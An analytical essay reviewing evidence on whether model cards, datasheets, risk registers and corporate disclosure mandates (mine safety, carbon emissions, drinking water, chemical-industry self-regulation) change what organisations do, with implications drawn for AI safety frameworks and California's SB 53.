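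Subpoenas also have limits. They usually follow an accident or a complaint, so they reveal most about companies that have already had visible failures. A company's lawyers review the files before handing them over and can dispute what the agency is entitled to see. The FTC must generally keep the material confidential while it investigates, and may never publish it if the case ends without a lawsuit. The public could then learn less from the investigation than from METR's redacted assessment.

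## Whether writing cards and risk registers changes the writers' work

Subpoenas and invited reviews can uncover what a developer did, but they rarely show whether writing a document influenced it. Advocates of documentation have long hoped that writing it would improve the work. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone who releases a dataset should answer standard questions about how they collected it and what it is suitable for. They wanted readers to choose data more carefully and dataset creators to think harder about their data while answering. If writing a system card prompts developers to think harder in the same way, it could make a model safer even if nobody outside the company reads the card.

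Researchers can test whether documentation changes engineers' work by randomly assigning some engineers to work with a document and others to work without one. Apart from the document, the groups then differ only by chance, though chance differences can be large in small groups. Researchers can also watch a real team write its documents, which shows how people behave under ordinary pressure but not what they would have done without them. Or they can compare a team's work before and after it adopts a document, but they must then rule out the effects of everything else that changed in between.

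### Engineers who read a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning practitioners a task with ethical problems built into it. In the task, a jewellery chain wanted to use its security cameras to recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour. The sample training data consisted of 171 photographs, about 89% of white people and 71% of men, so a system trained on such data would probably make more mistakes with women and people who aren't white. Boyd gave a datasheet to 11 participants chosen at random, and asked all 23 to think aloud for about 25 minutes while planning the work.

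Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. If the datasheet made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. In the interviews afterwards, everyone else named a problem too, except one person who had not read their datasheet. So most participants could see the problems, and the datasheet may have brought them to mind during the work. One participant skimmed the datasheet, joking about not caring, then read that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs and responded, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

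Boyd's experiment is encouraging but only indirectly relevant, because it tests whether a frank datasheet helps its readers, not whether writing one helps its author. Boyd wrote the datasheet, which stated that the photographs were mostly of white men and that the people in them might not have consented. Boyd also ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when participants in both groups may have been unusually alert to racial bias.

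### Prompting authors to complete a card

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) had participants write the documentation themselves. They built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which data scientists combine code and notes. It displays the sections of a model card next to the code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples and warns about empty sections. They told all 16 participants about model cards and randomly gave eight of them the tool. Each participant had to choose a model and complete its card, then build a new model and update the card. The card they started with contradicted the code in three places.

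Three of the eight people with the tool wrote about ethics, such as the model's use of race, and nobody in the other group did. Chance alone would put all three in the same group about 20% of the time. Because of a technical fault, one of the three didn't get the tool until the end of the second task, so the tool may have had little to do with what that person wrote.

The tool did not help people find mistakes. Those who had it corrected nine of the 24 contradictions in their cards, and those without it corrected ten. Bhat and colleagues studied what people wrote and how they wrote it, but did not check whether anyone who mentioned race then built the model differently. They also point out that a short laboratory session is a poor test of prompting, because they had just reminded everyone that model cards exist. Even so, no one without the tool wrote about ethics, despite the reminder.

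*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* describes interviews with 14 practitioners at a large technology company who answered datasheet questions themselves. They generally did not connect the questions with responsible AI, even though that was the main reason for asking them. The study had no comparison group, but it is evidence that the questions alone are not enough to make an author reflect.

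A direct test would require a large developer to ask a random half of its teams to draft a card before training ends, and then to compare how many problems each half fixed.

### A startup prepares for the EU AI Act

Field observation can at least show what happens when developers have to fit documentation around other work. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a startup that makes AI products for industry, where Jarvers worked as AI governance officer. The startup's products were not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare for the Act. The researchers condensed it into 14 requirements, and in November 2025 eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes deciding how to meet them.

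The team already met about half of the requirements, at least in part. For example, the Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The startup's chatbot already did this, so staff spent two hours checking it and recorded the result in a file. The file was accurate but led to no changes in the product.

The requirement to keep logs did lead to new work. Two developers spent about 32 hours installing software that records each step the AI takes, and the team soon used it to trace faults that customers had reported. But the developers had already wanted such a system for debugging, so the legal requirement may have brought the work forward, or they might have done it at the same time anyway.

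The team saw little connection between three requirements, including formal technical documentation, and product quality. The governance officer and three developers spent about eight hours diagramming the system's architecture, and the developers rated the benefits beyond compliance as "negligible". People engaged most with requirements they thought helped users or themselves, and least with those that seemed to serve auditors.

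This is one small company with an unusual interest in governance, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos tracked only three of the resulting actions, for eight weeks. Staff may also have been polite about the exercise, because a colleague ran it and the surveys were not anonymous. Still, seven of the eight agreed after the workshop that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources.

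### What developers write on Hugging Face

If writing a model card usually made developers examine their models' weaknesses, most cards would probably mention some. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in October 2022, when about 43% of the models there had one. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% on evaluation.

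Only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and in 542 of these the text matched a template from software that builds models automatically. Those developers could complete the section without thinking about the subject, so a full card is weak evidence that its author considered its contents. An empty section also doesn't show that the author ignored the subject.

Bhat and colleagues closely read 132 cards and similar documents. About 35% discussed bias or ethics, but fewer than 10% described a process for reducing these problems or gave any measurements. Hugging Face labels each model's description file as a model card and publishes guidance on writing one, but its files were, on average, about as informative as those of GitHub projects that did not mention model cards. Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the 50 cards from the site on the developers' behalf.

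Cards from companies, and from GitHub projects that voluntarily adopted the format, covered more. The format may help people who take it seriously, or careful developers may be more likely to adopt it. More recent cards have similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand how the model works.

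### Adding cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a card changes how often a model is downloaded. They sampled 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who was also a co-author wrote a detailed card for each model, spending about 40 minutes per card on average. The team uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart in November 2022, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. The control group was 92 similar models that did not receive new cards.

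In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group's did not change significantly. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2% and the control group's by 2.4%, so the new cards made no visible difference. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving, so it does not explain why the batches differed. With only 16 models in the second batch, a surge of interest in a handful of them could have produced the 29% rise.

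Among already popular models, those with more downloads do not have fuller cards. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, counted safety-related keywords in the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the counts (R² < 0.01). The developer mattered much more. Meta and Google used many of these keywords, while Alibaba used few for its Qwen models.

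The two findings can both be true. Some models get thousands of times more downloads than others, and a gain of 29% would be hard to detect among such large differences. Chae and colleagues also looked only at the top 500 models. Across the whole site in 2022, the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models were nearly three times as long as the average card, at 521 words against 191. Keywords are also a crude measure, because a standard warning that a model "may generate harmful content" counts the same as a description of a real test.

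Neither finding is direct evidence of whether documentation makes developers more careful. Downloads measure how readers respond, and in the trial the developers did not write the cards. Good documentation could also reduce downloads, because an honest card should put some people off a model that is unsuitable for them.

### Risk registers that nobody acts on

Researchers can't survey risk registers in this way, because organisations rarely publish them. The startup's experience suggests why staff might keep a register without using it. Its developers already looked for risks while debugging, testing and reviewing code. They classed the formal risk management that the EU requires as high effort and low impact, because they thought it served auditors and did not inform their own work.

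In *Deliberate Ignorance in Project Risk Management* (2010), Elmar Kutsch and Mark Hall examined why managers of IT projects treated some known risks as irrelevant. One reason was taboo, meaning that people felt they should not raise the subject. A risk register cannot help with risks that nobody is willing to write down. Helga Drummond argued in *MIS and Illusions of Control* (2011) that risk management tools can themselves be risky, because they may give managers a false sense of control.

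Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) explains why such records survive. Auditors often find it easier to check an organisation's control systems than the work itself, so organisations learn to produce evidence of good control. Power called the results "rituals of verification". A monthly meeting that reviews every entry in a register gives an auditor good evidence, whether or not it leads to any action. If staff hold the meetings and update the entries but nothing else changes, that is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described.

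An auditor with access to a developer's internal records could test whether its risk register affects its work. The auditor would compare dated versions of the register to find changes in each risk's owner, rating or budget, then check other records, such as staffing plans and engineering tickets, for work that followed. Suppose the ratings of 12 risks fell over a year. If staff had added a safeguard or run a new test before ten of those changes, the register at least reflects real work. If ten of the ratings fell in the week before a release without any new work to justify the changes, staff were probably changing the register to suit the release.

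The auditor could also compare the register with later incidents. For instance, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its contractors' platforms for 11 months. An auditor could ask whether any register listed that risk during those months, who owned it and when they last checked it. Whoever matches incidents to entries should be strict, since a vague entry such as "safeguards may fail" would match almost any incident.

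A low match rate between incidents and register entries could mean that the register works well or that staff filled it with irrelevant risks. If staff act on the risks they list, those risks should cause fewer incidents, and most of the remaining incidents will be ones that nobody foresaw. Records of the work that followed each entry help to tell the two cases apart. A worse result would be many incidents from risks that staff had listed and done nothing about. To estimate the register's effect, the auditor would also need to compare teams that keep one with similar teams that don't.

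### Surgical checklists

Surgery has much better outcome data than AI. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and count the instruments at the end. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) found that deaths fell by nearly half after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist.

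Hospitals across Ontario later adopted surgical safety checklists under a provincial policy. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used health records from 101 of these hospitals to compare the three months before each adopted its checklist with the three months after. They found no significant improvement in deaths, complications, readmissions or emergency visits.

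The table compares these results with two smaller before-and-after studies from *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eight hospitals worldwide** | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| **101 hospitals in Ontario** | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| **Orthopaedic surgery, UK** | 1.9% | 1.6% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
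| **Several kinds of surgery, US** | 0.9% | 1.0% | 3.13% (infections only) | 2.96% (infections only) |

Ontario's result does not prove that the checklist had no effect. The hospitals performed 109,341 procedures before adoption and 106,370 after. Based on those numbers alone, the data are compatible with anything from a tiny rise in deaths to a fall of about 18%, but not with a fall of nearly half. A fall that large would have meant about 350 fewer deaths in the three months after adoption, and the actual fall was about 60.

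One explanation is that many surgical teams in Ontario did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported their own compliance, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought their figures of 100% were unlikely to be right. Someone can tick a box for a check that nobody made. If that happened often, the Ontario results reflect the effect of requiring a form, while the results from the eight hospitals are closer to the effect of performing the checks.

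The improvement may also have come from the way hospitals introduced the checklist. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that deaths and complications fell in the eight hospitals although staff did not complete every item, and describes a debate about whether the list or a change in culture caused the improvement. A team that trains together and learns to speak up may make fewer mistakes with or without the list. But the American hospitals in the table combined the checklist with team training and coaching, and deaths did not fall. Infections after colorectal surgery did fall by half, but the study covered seven kinds of surgery, and with seven comparisons there is a 30% chance of at least one false positive.

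The original result may also have been too optimistic. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so their result would have included the effect of anything else that improved during the study. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, summarises a study of Scottish hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014 that associated the checklist with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and the study could not separate their effects.

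Staff use the surgical checklist while they can still stop the operation or give a missed antibiotic, an advantage many AI documents lack. A developer may write much of a system card after it has finished testing the model. California's SB 53 also applies to developers that would not have chosen to write a framework, so Ontario's experience is probably a better guide to the law's effects than the results from eight hospitals that took part in a study.

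## Measuring the effect of corporate disclosure against a comparison group

Most of the surgical studies compared hospitals only with their own past. Economists and accounting researchers who study disclosure laws can often do better, because a law usually covers some companies and not others. They use the companies a law doesn't cover to estimate what the covered companies would have done without it. Their studies concern pollution and workplace safety, not AI, but they come closer than any study of AI developers to measuring the effect C₁ − C₀.

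### Subtracting the general trend

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Researchers measure an outcome, such as the injury rate, in both groups before and after the law takes effect, and then calculate:

Effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

T₁ and T₂ are the average outcomes at the covered companies before and after the law, and U₁ and U₂ are the same averages at the uncovered companies.

Suppose a law makes listed companies publish their injury rates. The average rate then falls from 4.0 to 3.4 injuries per 100 workers at those companies, and from 4.0 to 3.8 at companies the law doesn't cover.

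Effect = (3.4 − 4.0) − (3.8 − 4.0) = −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4

Injuries were becoming rarer everywhere, so the best estimate is that the covered companies would have reached 3.8 without the law. A before-and-after comparison would have counted the whole fall of 0.6 as the law's effect.

The two groups don't have to start at the same rate. If the uncovered companies' rate had fallen from 5.0 to 4.8, the estimate would still be −0.4. But the method assumes that without the law, both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount. If the covered companies had already ordered safer machinery that would have cut their rate by 0.5 anyway, the law's true effect would be −0.1.

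Researchers can't check this assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years. They can also run a placebo test, in which they repeat the calculation as if the law had begun a few years earlier. If the test shows an effect, something other than the law is driving the groups apart. Neither check can rule out an event that affected only the covered companies in the year the law began.

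If uncovered companies copy their covered rivals, the comparison underestimates the law's effect. Imitation among AI developers would distort estimates of their frameworks' effects in the same way. The comparison also underestimates the law's effect if covered companies improve before the law takes effect, because the "before" figure then includes part of that effect.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

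In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to list their serious safety citations in their financial reports. If an inspector issues an imminent danger order, the owner must also file a special notice within four business days.

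Anyone could already look up these citations on the mine-safety regulator's website, but it was only about the 54,500th most visited site in the United States, and its records often named a subsidiary instead of the parent company. The law therefore changed who was likely to see the information.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 affected companies with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC, using data from 2002 to 2013. Citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the affected mines, relative to the others. The study counted only injuries that led to death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence, because mines can hide minor injuries more easily.

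Government inspectors write the citations, so citations are better evidence than a company's own account. But inspectors might have become more lenient, recording minor citations in place of severe ones because they knew investors would read about the severe ones. Minor citations would then have risen or at least held steady. Christensen and colleagues found that minor citations, which owners do not have to disclose, fell too.

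The two groups of mines had followed similar trends before 2010, but the disaster itself might have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at 2006, when two accidents in West Virginia killed 14 miners and Congress passed a safety law for all mines. Newspaper coverage and Google searches about mine safety peaked even higher that year than in 2010, yet the two groups responded alike. Public outrage is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap that opened after 2010.

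The pressure may have come from investors. Before the law, share prices did not react detectably when the regulator posted an imminent danger order online. After the law, they fell by an average of 0.70% over five trading days. Prices fell by about 2% after a company's first special notice and by about 0.55% after later ones. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, particularly funds that advertise socially responsible investment. The evidence on prices is weaker than that on safety, because it rests on at most 206 notices and several results are only marginally significant.

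Along with this improvement, coal output per hour worked fell by 7.1% at the affected mines compared with the others. Christensen and colleagues estimate that this raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. (The paper's abstract gives 0.9% as the fall in productivity, but the analysis shows it is the extra labour cost.) Companies also became somewhat more likely to close their most dangerous mines.

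### Carbon emissions in British annual reports

A British rule from 2013 had a similar design. It requires listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Many factories already reported their emissions to a public register, because the EU's Emissions Trading System made companies hold an allowance for each tonne they emitted. But an outsider who wanted a company's total had to find out which factories it owned and add up their emissions.

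*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares 24 British companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in western Europe from 2009 to 2018. After the British disclosure mandate began, the British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others. Emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10%, so the British companies were not simply producing less.

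This result is unusually credible because independent verifiers check the figures in the register, and the method of measurement did not change when the British rule began. Downar and colleagues also left out power stations. Including them would have made the rule look more effective than it was, because Britain introduced an extra carbon charge for electricity producers in the same year.

Still, 24 companies is a small group, and the register covers only direct emissions in Europe. A company could appear cleaner by buying electricity instead of burning its own fuel, or by moving production to another continent. The same regulations also required companies to report on other environmental matters, which may have contributed to the result.

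Jouvenot and Krueger (2019) studied the same rule in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* and estimated a larger fall in emissions, about 16%. According to Downar and colleagues, the 16% figure relied on emissions that companies had disclosed voluntarily and on estimates by private data providers. The gap may mean companies' own figures exaggerate improvement, but the two studies also cover different companies. The 8% estimate is safer because it rests on verified data.

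Downar and colleagues found no significant change in the British companies' gross margins. But they cite a study by Chen and colleagues (2018) in which companies became less profitable after the Chinese government made them publish social responsibility reports, while Chinese cities became less polluted.

### Letters about drinking water

American water suppliers have had to produce an annual report for their customers since 1998, with a list of any violations of drinking water standards. The law sets different duties for suppliers of different sizes:

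| Customers | What the supplier must do with the report |
|---|---|
| **Up to 500** | Provide it on request |
| **501 to 9,999** | Publish it, for example in a local newspaper |
| **10,000 or more** | Mail it to customers |
| **100,000 or more** | Mail it and post it online |

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the duty to mail reports reduced violations by 30% to 44%.

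Bennear and Olmstead later repeated the analysis for the whole country with Baker, in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2022). They used data on 46,900 suppliers and matched those above each size threshold with similar ones below it. Suppliers that had to publish a report had about 0.039 fewer health violations a year than they otherwise would have, a 33% fall from their average of 0.119. Placebo tests for 1994 to 1997 showed no effect, and the improvement lasted for at least the four years in the data.

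The 33% figure measures the effect of a different duty from the one in Massachusetts, so it doesn't confirm that result. In Massachusetts, the fall came from having to mail the report. In the national study, it came from having to publish the report at all, and the extra duty to mail it had no clear effect. The 33% figure is also sensitive to which suppliers are included. Baker and colleagues could no longer detect an effect when they left out the 4,147 suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and adjusted for size as in their preferred analysis.

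Water suppliers have no obvious reason to respond. Households can't switch suppliers, and the effect did not vary with local incomes or politics, as it might have if angry customers were behind it. Baker and colleagues think the duty to report each year led operators to pay more attention and improve their processes. But they had no data on what operators did, so they reached this explanation mainly by ruling out others. Their explanation resembles the hope behind datasheets for AI, that preparing a document improves the author's work.

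Some suppliers may also have avoided recording violations. Earlier research on Massachusetts, also involving Bennear, found signs that suppliers timed or chose their water samples strategically. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because the necessary records were on paper at more than 46,000 suppliers. Suppliers might also have added more disinfectant, which kills bacteria but creates by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues found no rise in violations of the by-product limits, but such violations were too rare for a firm conclusion.

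### Pollution that moves, or disappears only on paper

Since 2010, American facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that power plants subject to this rule cut their emission rates by 7% compared with other plants. The effect was stronger at plants belonging to listed companies. However, a company can improve the figure it has to publish without fixing the underlying problem.

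But many companies own both covered and uncovered plants, and Yang and colleagues found signs that these companies had shifted emissions to the uncovered ones. In a later version of the paper, they report that the reduction no longer holds for companies as a whole.

Such shifting also distorts the comparison. Suppose a company moves some of its production from a covered plant to a small one that doesn't have to report:

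| Tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covered plant** | 100,000 | 93,000 | −7,000 |
| **Uncovered plant** | 15,000 | 22,000 | +7,000 |
| **Whole company** | 115,000 | 115,000 | 0 |

A researcher who used the uncovered plant as the comparison would calculate an effect of −7,000 − 7,000 = −14,000 tonnes, although the company emits as much as before. Researchers can avoid this error by measuring the whole company's emissions, as Downar and colleagues did within Europe.

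Even a company's published total may omit most of the emissions it is responsible for. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain are on average 11.4 times as large as those from its own operations and the energy it buys. A company could therefore reduce its published total considerably by paying a supplier to do its most polluting work.

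Some reported reductions may not have happened. American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public EPA database, the Toxics Release Inventory, and largely estimate the amounts themselves. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared these reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. For lead and nitric acid, the factories reported large drops that the monitor readings did not match.

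### Companies that choose to take part

Voluntary schemes are harder to evaluate because companies choose whether to join, a problem called selection. If the most careful companies join, they will perform better than the rest even if the scheme does nothing. If companies join to repair a bad reputation, a useful scheme may look harmful. Researchers can compare each company's rate of improvement before and after it joined, which removes lasting differences between companies. But a company may join just as it is planning to improve, and the scheme will then appear to have caused improvement that would have happened anyway.

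The American chemical industry set up its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but they set their own goals and assessed their own progress. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. The association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

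In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the releases in the Toxics Release Inventory by each chemical's toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, as were larger companies and those with well-known names.

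In the simpler statistical models, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test has little power, because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. So the data give no sign that the programme helped, and only tentative evidence that it did harm.

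The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and a member could truthfully have advertised its own large reductions. But non-members improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it. If so, it helped clean up the industry while making its members look worse by comparison. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

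Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later reached a less favorable conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants owned by non-members.

Voluntary reporting to governments has had similar trouble. The US Department of Energy ran a registry where companies could report cuts in greenhouse gases. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared these reported cuts with the companies' actual emissions and found that participants reported reductions while increasing their emissions. A summary of the research, also titled *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, adds that non-participants cut their emissions more. Participants could do this without lying because the registry let them report individual projects, so a utility could list the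 emissions saved by upgrading one power station and leave out the increase at another.

Outside audits seem to separate companies that are serious about disclosure from the rest. *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* examines large American companies that answer an annual climate questionnaire from CDP, a non-profit. Total emissions rose at companies that had adopted carbon management practices but whose disclosures had not been audited. By one measure, though, even basic transparency was associated with lower emissions for the amount of business done. Companies that pay for an audit may be those with good results to show, so the audits did not necessarily cause the difference.

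### What became of the targets for 2020

Companies also publish promises about future emissions, which resemble the promises in AI safety frameworks more closely than a pollution figure does. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) checked the outcomes for 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. They found that 88 had missed their targets, and that the targets of another 320 had disappeared, so outsiders could not tell whether those companies had met them.

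The failure rate is therefore at least 8% (88 of 1,041), and could be as high as 39% if every vanished target was also a failure. It is probably well above 8%, because a company that has met its target has good reason to announce it. Some companies may also have met their targets with little effort, because the pandemic cut industrial activity and travel in 2020.

The media covered only three of the 88 failures. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices, media sentiment or rating agencies' environmental scores. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, shareholder proposals did not change significantly either, and the media were more likely to report on a target when the company had disclosed the outcome. A company that missed its target could therefore usually avoid bad publicity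 by not disclosing the outcome.

This study measures adherence and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the targets changed companies' emissions.

A second study by the same three researchers, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), suggests that investors care more about targets when companies set them. Across 2,417 announcements, share prices tended to fall afterwards, and they fell further when the company's disclosure was more credible. The companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more. Investors apparently expected real cuts to be expensive and could roughly tell which companies intended to make them. The researchers suggest that companies set targets anyway because they expect to benefit once climate regulation arrives, and because some executives' pay depends on environmental goals.

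### Broader sustainability reports

Newer laws require companies to report on many subjects at once, from pollution to human rights. The EU adopted one in 2014 for large listed companies and other large organisations of public interest, and their first reports covered 2017. In *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (2022), Peter Fiechter, Jörg-Markus Hitz and Nico Lehmann compared the affected companies with similar American ones. The European companies expanded their social and environmental activities, and the increase was concentrated among those that had previously done and reported little. We would expect the effect there, since leading companies already did most of what the law was meant to encourage.

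The increase began before the law took effect. Companies seem to have prepared early so that they would have something to report, so a study using 2017 as its starting point would have missed part of the effect. The same may be true of California's SB 53, which developers could see coming well before January 2026.

The researchers had to measure these activities with a commercial database that relies heavily on what companies publish. Some of the apparent increase may therefore reflect existing practices that companies had not previously disclosed, a problem that also affects scorecards of AI developers. Studies of a single pollutant avoid most of this problem, but they provide little evidence about how companies respond to a report that covers dozens of topics.

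The EU has since adopted a more demanding directive that sets detailed common standards and requires outside assurance. In 2025 it postponed the directive for most companies, so there is little evidence yet on whether these additions matter.

### Which conditions went with real change

The table compares the seven disclosure rules and schemes for which researchers examined a specific outcome.

| | Who produced the published figures | Comparable across companies? | Result |
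|---|---|---|---|
| **Mine-safety records (US)** | Government inspectors | Yes | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries |
| **Carbon in annual reports (UK)** | Companies, under common standards | Yes | About 8% lower emissions |
| **Drinking water reports (US)** | Suppliers, testing against legal limits | Yes | About 33% fewer health violations in the main analysis |
| **Power plant emissions (US)** | Companies, reporting to the EPA | Yes | 7% lower rates at covered plants, but no fall for whole companies |
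| **Responsible Care** | Companies, assessing themselves | No | No better than non-members |
| **Voluntary greenhouse gas registry (US)** | Companies, choosing what to report | No | Reported cuts while emissions rose |
| **Emissions targets for 2020** | Companies, often not reporting at all | Partly | Effect unknown, 31% of targets vanished |

The best results come from the mines and the British companies. In both cases, someone other than the company checked the data that researchers used, and much of it was already public. Pressure on a company works only if the company expects outsiders to believe bad news and be able to check good news. The Gujarat experiment supports this, since polluting plants cut their emissions when their auditors began to report truthfully.

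Readers need comparable figures to tell whether a company's number is normal. Such figures can also help companies. Sorabh Tomar, in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023), found that American facilities cut emissions by about 8% after the EPA began publishing their emissions data, and gives evidence that managers were comparing their plants with those of their peers. Ratings can't easily replace common measures, because rating agencies often disagree about the same company.

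An audience can put pressure on a company only if it can penalise the company and wants its conduct to improve. Investors met both conditions with the mines. With climate targets, they seem to have penalised the companies whose promises were most believable, which would give a company a reason to promise less. Water suppliers' violations apparently fell even though their customers had almost no power over them, so disclosure may sometimes work without outside pressure, because managers start paying attention to the reported number.

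Penalties are harder to assess, because the disclosure laws that seem to have worked all came on top of older rules. Inspectors could already fine or close an unsafe mine, the British companies already needed an allowance for every tonne, and water suppliers already faced legal limits on contaminants. These rules applied to both groups in each comparison, so they don't explain the difference between the groups. But disclosure may have worked by reinforcing them. None of these studies can show whether publishing the same figures would change much where the conduct is legal and free. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful voluntary programmes also tend to depend on outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on third parties that check compliance.

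Seven cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially because the conditions tend to occur together. The mandatory schemes had common measures and legal force, and the voluntary ones mostly had neither. Studies that find a law had an effect may also be easier to publish, so successes may be over-represented.

Unlike Responsible Care, California's SB 53 has penalties, but AI developers still choose their own thresholds and tests, much as the chemical companies chose their own goals, and nobody else has to measure the results. The law's incident reports are more like the mine-safety records, because outsiders such as Hugging Face may notice an incident independently. The reports would be more useful for comparing developers if each one also stated how much testing or use had taken place, so that incidents could be divided by that amount, as Christensen and colleagues divided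 citations by the hours inspectors spent in the mines.

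## Comparison studies with only a dozen AI developers

Even the small study of Britain's carbon rule had 24 companies covered by the rule and 104 outside it. Only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, and the same laws cover most of the large ones. Nobody appears to have compared covered and uncovered AI developers to see whether a documentation rule changed how they test or protect their models. Two studies come fairly close, one of edits to safety frameworks and the other of delayed releases.

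### Which developers the rules separate

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework only if they exceed both a computing-power threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a developer that exceeds only the computing-power threshold must still publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses.

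With thousands of developers, a researcher could compare those with revenue just above $500 million to those just below, which should be alike in most other ways. But few AI developers are likely to be near that line, the leading ones are all on the same side of it, and many don't disclose their revenue or computing power. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the state laws as covering effectively any major frontier developer in the world, because they apply to any model that people in the state can use.

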